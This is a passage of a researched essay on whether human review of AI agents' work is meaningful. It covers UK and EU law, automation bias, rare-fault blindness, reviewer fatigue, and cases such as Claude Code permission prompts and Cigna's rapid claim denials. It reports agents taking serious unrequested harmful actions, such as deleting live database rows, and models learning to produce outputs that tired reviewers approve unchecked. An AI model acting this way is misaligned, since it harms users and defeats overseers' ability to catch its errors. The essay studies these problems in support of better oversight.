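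None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the amending law's publication date as 24 July 2026 and sets out the new schedule. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

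According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm note, an Annex III system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that often changes its agents' models and tools will therefore need to know which changes are substantial.

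### The UK test of meaningful involvement

British law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must provide safeguards. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards.

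The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The human should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should record how the person was involved.

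Most of these criteria can be checked against records. Timestamps show whether the review came before the decision took effect, and access logs show whether anyone opened the relevant data. A history of altered decisions is good evidence of authority, though a lack of alterations proves little if the system has made few errors. The criteria don't directly cover fatigue, workload or motives, so an organisation could address every criterion and still have a reviewer without self-control or fitting intentions.

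The ICO wants these criteria applied every time a human makes a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot-checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If the reviewer at the better of the two hypothetical insurers spends five of the six hours on the ten large claims, each of those gets 30 minutes, and each of the 990 routine claims gets about 3.6 seconds. The large claims would probably meet the criteria, but the routine ones would almost certainly fail, even with a recorded human approval for each. Any routine decision with a significant effect on the customer would then count as solely automated.

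At the other insurer, spending 21.6 seconds per claim would make all 1,000 approvals doubtful. Neither company would necessarily be breaking the law, which now permits many automated decisions if safeguards are in place. But neither could avoid the safeguards by pointing to its approval count. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that employers apparently often misjudge this, as the regulator found that recruitment tools they described as decision support often had no meaningful human involvement. The draft covers individual decisions, so it leaves open whether carefully checking a sample of claims might protect customers better than glancing at all of them.

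The draft also departs from the philosophers on design. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a designer's understanding can help put a system under meaningful control. The ICO says designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Both positions make sense for their purposes. A well-designed collective may serve most customers well, but a customer with an unusual claim needs someone who can review it and change the result.

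The guidance is not yet final, as far as the public record shows. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gives winter 2026 for the final version. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

How the criteria will apply to a chain of agents is also unsettled. The ICO asked companies for evidence on AI agents by 20 November, to inform both its guidance and a statutory code. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the 30 requests concerns how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages. At an insurer, the fraud agent's score might decide a claim long before a person sees it. If the final reviewer has no practical way to question that score,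 their review may come too late to be meaningful.

### When oversight excuses the system or blames the operator

Sterz and colleagues summarise Ben Green's objection to requiring human oversight at all. Green, who studies government use of algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents that called for human involvement or discretion, and found too little evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them. Some people rely too heavily on automated outputs, while others override outputs that were right. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed system by assuring the public that a human is in charge while the flaws remain. It is also ironic that organisations often buy these systems to improve on human judgment and then appoint humans to correct them.

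In reply, Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did catch automated errors, and to designs that divide the work sensibly. In one such design, the machine produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has a single answer, the machine proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. People restricted to the set made more accurate decisions on certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues therefore consider the evidence mixed and warn against abandoning oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective.

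That reply defends oversight where someone has shown that it works, but not laws based on the assumption that it works everywhere, which were Green's main target. Green proposes instead that institutions produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so, and nothing in the reply counts against that. The British approach answers part of the objection, because an approval without substance gives a company no legal credit, but this works only if someone examines the approvals.

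The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The claims professional with 21.6 seconds could easily be blamed in this way for a wrong payment, because theirs is the only human name in the approval record.

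The theories of control all imply that such blame is undeserved. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who lacked causal power or sufficient knowledge was not morally responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a property of proportionate responsibility, which would rule out the arrangement in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that blame without control may be hard to uphold in court as well as unfair. Their tracing condition directs attention to whoever set up the choice, which at the insurer would include the manager who decided how many claims one person should approve.

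Operators seem to notice whether they have a meaningful choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without such a choice felt less knowledgeable than people who had it, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. An employer or an angry customer may judge the overseer's part differently. The ICO holds that organisations remain accountable for personal data when they hand work to AI agents. The customer can therefore pursue the organisation, but this does not stop the organisation from disciplining the reviewer. A reviewer would have a better defence with a record of what the collective supplied, how much time the queue allowed for review, and whether anyone acted on earlier complaints about either.

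## Why reviewers approve without checking

A reviewer may approve a claim unread for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. The simplest is lack of time. Suppose a proper check at the hypothetical insurer takes 12 minutes, with the policy, the photographs and the calculation all open. In six hours, the single reviewer can check 30 of the day's 1,000 claims, or 3%, and must approve the rest on some weaker basis. Checking them all would take 200 hours, or 34 reviewers.

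If 20 of the claims are faulty and the reviewer picks 30 at random, those 30 will include 0.6 faulty claims on average, and none on about 54% of days. Even a reviewer who catches every fault in the claims they fully check would need more time or a better way of choosing claims to improve on this.

Reid and colleagues, at the Gradient Institute in Australia, describe a condition they call "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. The volume of actions grows with the number of agents. People then begin to over-trust the outputs, approve by reflex after repeated requests, and disengage. In time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. All this can happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

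One recommended control is a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows the system down, pauses low-priority agents, or adds reviewers. With this limit, the insurer would have to cut the queue to 30 claims, hire 33 more people, or stop saying that a person checks every payment.

Arithmetic is enough to show that people reviewing AI agents' work will run short of time. The other parts of saturation are claims about how people behave. The evidence for them comes from experiments, some of which resemble the review of an agent collective more closely than others.

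### Accepting the machine's answer

Giving reviewers more time would not fix automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's output on trust. A related problem is complacency, where reviewers monitor a system less after it has worked well for a while. A complacent reviewer doesn't open the weather record, while a reviewer with automation bias may open it, see that it covers the wrong suburb and still accept the agent's conclusion.

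*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested this with a language model. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

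Assessors who did not know each physician's group then scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained wrong advice, so the effect on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

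The physicians had more time per case than the insurer's proper check requires, so a 21.6-second queue can't explain the result. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit the other group probably got from good advice. Some gap might have appeared even if no physician had believed a wrong recommendation.

A second trial suggests that reviewers do better when they know where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose output again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the ratings came from three other language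 models, so a physician who relies on them shifts some trust from ChatGPT to those models. If all three got a case wrong, a green light could do more harm than no light.

Experts also miss many errors when checking is their explicit task. *EduPanel* (2026) describes three AI agents that rate teaching videos together, so reviewing their ratings is similar to boundary review. The researchers planted errors among the ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

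The most direct evidence about people who oversee agents comes from the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but none of their checks could have revealed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. They sometimes misread the evidence. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A visible failure could make them check more carefully, but the effect did not always last.

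A log of these people's activity would have looked like diligent review. Some may have trusted the agent too much, and others may not have known which test to run. Automation bias is well supported for people who take advice from a language model, but the evidence is thinner for long agent runs, where it is harder to separate misplaced trust from a lack of skill.

### Missing faults because they are rare

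Most of what a good collective produces is sound, which makes its remaining faults harder to catch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

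In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough to keep the overall cancer rate at about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer.

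The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than the cancer rate. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues point out that one would expect this to reduce the radiologists' motivation, yet the radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory.

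*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, which signal detection theory calls a shift in threshold, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The average effect was large, at 1.80 standardised units, but probably overstated. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data.

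The effect was also stronger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens their expectation of finding nothing. A boundary reviewer seldom gets immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. Without feedback, the bias can reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites work by Levari and colleagues in which people applied a category more broadly as examples of it became rare. A claims reviewer in that position might start sending back claims for trivial irregularities. But the mammogram study found a large rise in misses even though nobody told the radiologists when they missed an inserted cancer.

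Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among L shapes 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity often added little to their predictions of accuracy. They conclude that rarity probably still has some direct effect, and suspect that the frequent questions made people more alert.

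Haste is another explanation. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew a target was there but had already pressed the wrong key. When they could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. A payment system could hold each approved claim for a minute so that reviewers can correct theirs. The delay would help a reviewer who noticed the wrong suburb just after clicking, but not one who never opened the weather record.

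Some kinds of fault can also be much rarer than the overall fault rate suggests. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by a similar number of percentage points. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the insurer, 2% of claims may be faulty while only one in 2,000 has a storm in the wrong suburb. A reviewer who is good at finding common calculation errors could still miss nearly all the storm errors.

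Adding reviewers may not help if the rarity of what they are looking for biases them all in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

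If each reviewer has the same independent chance *p* of being right, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.489, the majority catches 48.4% of the cancerous cells, slightly fewer than one student alone. An insurer could avoid this by letting any one of three reviewers stop a claim instead of voting. If their errors were independent, they would together catch 1 − 0.511³, or 87%, of the faults. The true figure would be lower because people who work through the same queue tend to make the same mistakes. The false alarms of all three would also add up.

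All of these experiments used images. Spotting a shape is a different task from comparing two documents, which may be the only way to find a fault in a claim. Applying the low-prevalence effect to the review of AI agents' work is therefore an extrapolation from radiology, baggage screening and the laboratory. The effect probably does carry over to some extent, since it mainly changes people's readiness to report a problem rather than their eyesight.

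Better agents can also make customers safer even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of faults. If the agents make 20 faults a day and the insurer's reviewer catches 70% of them, six get through. If the agents improve until they make only two faults a day and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%, an average of 1.2 get through, although the reviewer now catches less than one fault a day instead of 14.

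### Fatigue and lost skill

At 21.6 seconds per claim, a reviewer reaches the 300th approval after 108 minutes, with more than four hours left. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates fatigue with a reviewer at the 300th routine approval, but its results come from a model, not from tests on people. Much of the evidence about tired overseers of agents is similarly indirect. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite developers who describe the work as "stultifying" and as babysitting the outputs. These accounts make approval fatigue plausible but do not show how fast a reviewer's catch rate falls over a shift.

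A company could look for reviewer fatigue in its own records. Mitchell and colleagues propose a drop in review time while the approval rate stays constant as one warning sign. A reviewer who had become quicker at the job would show the same pattern, so the company would also need to know whether the reviewer still caught faults.

Breaks and shorter shifts can relieve fatigue, but loss of skill is slower and harder to reverse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a system takes over more of the work, its human operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in a position paper, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A claims handler who has read only summaries for three years may no longer notice an implausible payout. A quiet queue doesn't solve the problem either,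 because a reviewer who rarely needs to intervene gets little practice.

The evidence that people lose skill when they oversee AI agents is suggestive. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In an early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. But developers who take these shortcuts may still be able to do a full check, and writing an essay is a different task from reviewing one. Studies that followed reviewers for a year or more and tested them without AI would be stronger evidence. For now, skill loss among overseers of agents is a reasonable inference from older automation.

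Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training a model, the model is rewarded for whatever a tired reviewer found easy to approve. It may then produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which the next reviewer will find even easier to approve without checking. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval isn't a reliable sign of correctness.

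Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This explains why the job is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. They have a better answer to the objection that clearer explanations and logs will be enough. They agree that these would help, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader's judgment, and that reviewers will still be exhausted by a demanding shift, whatever interface they use.

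Reid and colleagues suggest having people make some decisions themselves to maintain their skills. If the insurer's reviewer settled five claims a day without seeing the agents' conclusions, at 12 minutes each, this would take an hour and leave time for 25 full checks instead of 30. The reviewer would catch slightly fewer errors now, but should still be able to catch them in a few years.

### When it is reasonable to look less

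A reviewer who approves without checking may have meant to check but lost focus, or may have decided, perhaps rightly, that a check wasn't worth the time. Evans and colleagues call the response to low prevalence "probably adaptive" in most circumstances, since it is usually wise to doubt that one has seen something very rare.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through the calculation for a financial statement with nine lines to check. Each lookup takes three minutes, and a missed error loses ten hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of statements contain an error. In the experiment, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and nine caught all of them, so the single lookup caught almost three times as many errors per minute as the full check. The reviewers were AI models, so their behaviour is weak evidence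 of how people behave, but the same calculation applies to both.

At the insurer, 2% of claims are faulty and a full check takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer who checks claims at random needs 10 hours on average to find one fault. That much work would not be worth doing to save A$250 on spoiled food, but it might be for a large claim.

Experience can also justify checking less, but only if the reviewer actually checked the earlier claims. Suppose a reviewer has thoroughly checked 500 claims and found them all sound. If 2% of claims were faulty, the chance of this would be about one in 24,000, so the reviewer has good reason to believe that the fault rate is much lower. But a reviewer who only glanced at the claims, and would have noticed one fault in ten, would find no faults in 500 claims about 37% of the time, even with a fault rate of 2%. A reviewer who read nothing would find no faults at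 all. Many reviewers may therefore feel that experience justifies checking less when they have only a record of their own approvals.

A reviewer's pay can give them a reason to check less than the company needs. Suppose a missed fault costs an insurer A$5,000 and a full check costs it A$12 in wages. The insurer gains from a check whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 0.24%. Suppose also that each full check reduces the reviewer's speed bonus by A$12, while a missed fault costs the reviewer an average of A$100, because most are never traced back. The reviewer gains from a check only when the chance of a fault exceeds 12%. If 2% of claims are faulty, the reviewer has a financial reason to skip checks that the insurer wants done. Training reviewers about automation bias would not change either threshold.

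Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding good oversight, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. Laboratory research gives some support for using rewards. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a similar benefit from motivation. These were search tasks, so how much a bonus for caught faults would improve the review of agents' work is still unknown. But the results suggest that attention depends partly on what people expect to gain from it, so a manager who finds that reviewers have stopped checking should examine the bonus scheme before blaming their concentration.

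## Evidence of rubber-stamping in practice

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be checking carefully and finding little wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items contain a fault. One reviewer reads every item and rejects all 20 faulty ones, plus 10 sound ones by mistake. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random to appear diligent. Both approve 97% of the items, but the careful reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and the other averages 3%.

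The approval rate is 1 − *fc* − (1 − *f*)*a*, where *f* is the share of items with a fault, *c* is the catch rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly stops. A company that knows only its approval rate can't work out *f*, *c* or *a*. To show that reviewers aren't checking, it needs a known fault that they let through, or some sign that they didn't read the item, such as a review time of a second or two.

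### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, describes a large test it ran with known faults. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built only for the study, and Claude Code asked for their permission during the work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under test.

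Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. The refusal rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, the classifier that now makes most of these decisions by default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

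Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading prompts once they have seen many harmless ones. However, testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more hasty people from the start. Knowing how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous prompt would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

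The experimenters knew that the command was dangerous, so all 910 approvals were misses. This makes the result much better evidence of poor checking than any approval rate, but it doesn't show what each tester did wrong. Some presumably clicked without reading. Others may have read the command and not understood the danger, or understood it and assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. Reading times might have distinguished these groups, but Anthropic doesn't report any.

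The testers also had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database was at risk would have more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6% may be too low for people at work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which favours auto mode and appeared in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant requests for approval will not produce safe behaviour. He wanted more independent confirmation of a different claim in the announcement, about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment on human approvals either.

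The 13.6% figure also comes from single actions, so it does not carry over to boundary review. The testers saw one command at a time, in the middle of other work. A boundary reviewer is at least there to judge the work, but a fault in that work may be much harder to see than a clearly dangerous command, so a claims professional could pay closer attention than these testers did and still catch a smaller share of problems.

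### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Anthropic also reports that people using Claude Code in their own work approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 99% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so users who approve 97% could be refusing too many.

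Users refuse 3% of all prompts, and most prompts are harmless. In the experiment, testers late in a session refused 5% of dangerous prompts. If they refused harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users do, they could barely tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones by that point. The comparison is rough because the testers and users are different people doing different work. Anthropic could have made it exact by publishing how many routine prompts the testers refused.

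Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People who never read anything would not do this, so at least some users who approve nearly every command do engage with plans. But part of the difference in rejection rates must come from the nature of the request. A user can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, or because the plan made them realise they asked for the wrong thing. A command to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with. The gap of 36 percentage points therefore reflects both closer attention and more reasons to object, and it does not show whether users reject the faulty plans.

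Many users no longer review commands at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off. Commands that run this way are unchecked but not rubber-stamped, because there is no approval to mislead anyone. The record is therefore more accurate than if the user had clicked through the prompts without reading them.

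These rules also complicate Anthropic's evidence about real harm. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, assessing how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions in manual mode, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Unlike the paid testers, these users had a stake in the outcome. But a harmful command in manual mode may have run under one of the user's own rules, without anyone seeing a prompt. The 6.3% is evidence that manual mode lets serious mistakes through, but not that a person looked at each one and approved it.

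### Recruiters who read only the high scorers

Recruitment offers evidence about decisions with real consequences for other people. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026 according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026), draws on what more than 30 employers voluntarily told the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used tools that score candidates on written applications and skills tests. Hiring managers were supposed to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose who advanced to the next stage.

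The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers treated candidates differently depending on their scores. They considered the profiles and answers of high scorers, but the ICO often saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low scorers, whose rejections they rubber-stamped or left entirely to the software. In one case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the rejections of red candidates as solely automated decisions.

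An average review time can hide this pattern. Suppose a manager spends six minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones. The average is 74 seconds per candidate, which might reassure an auditor, even though four out of five candidates got only three seconds. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are checking should therefore separate review times by the machine's recommendation.

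The manager is also unlikely to discover the mistake. An unsuitable candidate with a green rating will probably do badly at the interview, but a suitable candidate with a red rating is never interviewed. So the red ratings will seem reliable to the manager even if they aren't.

This is evidence of absent checking rather than frequent refusal, because it concerns what managers did with the material in front of them. The evidence is qualitative, and the ICO gives no review times or error rates. The ICO also describes its report as the product of voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation, and employers that volunteered to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest. The report can't establish how many rejected candidates deserved to go further, and some of the managers' glances may have been enough to confirm that an applicant lacked a required qualification.

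### Medical claims at 1.2 seconds each

Measured review times are available for one large American health insurer, Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system, which checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

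According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..." A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 denials by a single medical director in two months. That many denials would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 24,200 hours at the 12 minutes that a proper check takes at the hypothetical insurer.

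If these accounts are accurate, nobody was checking the claims, because no doctor can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone compare it with a coverage policy. The hypothetical reviewer with 21.6 seconds per claim has 18 times as long. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that making doctors review each rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more of them. On that account, the doctors' inattention was part of the design, so better training would not have changed it.

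An unchecked denial can still be correct. Muney said that the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and if the list was medically sound, most denials may have been right. The report describes one that was wrong, for a $350 vitamin D test taken by Nick van Terheyden, a physician. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but seven months after the test an independent reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, or about 15,000 of the 300,000. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would not have shown whether the other 285,000 denials were correct.

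Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Customers sued in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure, but only as an allegation, since a judge must accept factual allegations as true at that stage. The judge allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty to continue, as MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them.

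Three of the six named plaintiffs turned out not to have a PxDx denial. Cigna said in a sworn statement that such denials come with a particular letter, which these three had never received, and they had no evidence to the contrary. People outside a company evidently find it hard to learn whether anyone reviewed their case. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied most of the allegations, including that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

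The case is still some way from trial. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (August 2026), the two sides report that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that depositions have begun. They proposed a deadline of 15 March 2027 for finishing their arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Cigna's documents may show exactly what the doctors saw and for how long, but no court has yet made a finding on this.

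PxDx compares codes with a list and has no agents that plan or check one another's work. But the doctor's position resembles that of a boundary reviewer, who also receives a finished decision and can approve it with a click. One difference is that Cigna's doctors were signing refusals to pay, so rubber-stamping can produce a long record of denials that looks like strict scrutiny.

### Who reviews the code that agents write

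Public software projects on GitHub provide far larger samples, because the site records who commented on each pull request and who approved it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

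These figures do not show that developers neglect AI work in particular. In repositories that contained pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's work. The remaining comments include short notes such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so a human comment does not always mean that someone inspected the code. Silence does not prove neglect either. Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review because they cannot tell from the records whether someone read the code and had nothing to add.

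Other researchers get very different figures for how much agent code goes unreviewed, and much of the variation comes from what they count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 repositories over time, while Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers a small sample from one month. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) looks for comments on accepted changes, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) includes changes that a person and an AI tool made together.

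| Source | Changes counted | What counts as unreviewed | Share unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' changes merged in February 2026 | No human review, even by the person who submitted the change | About 12% |
| Amplifying | 230 agents' changes merged in May and June 2026 | No human reviewer apart from the author | 44.3% |
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 pull requests by agents | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 61.4% |
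| *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* | 6,819 accepted pull requests by agents | No review comments | 78.0% |
| *On Autopilot?* | Merged changes by a person and an AI together | No outside review or comment | 79.0% |

In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, the share of agents' merged changes that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for changes that people wrote. Projects that merge some work unreviewed also seem to choose which work. They left 69% of the agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as a judgment about risk.

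Much of the new reviewing comes from the developer who started the agent. On average, that developer was the only human reviewer of 40.1% of a project's agent changes, whereas authors were the only human reviewers of 21.5% of human changes. Somebody else took part in about 25% of the agent changes and 48% of the human ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these figures support opposite conclusions, because the developer is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author but is checking their own work if the agent is only a tool. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found a similar pattern in merging, which the submitter did for 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's.

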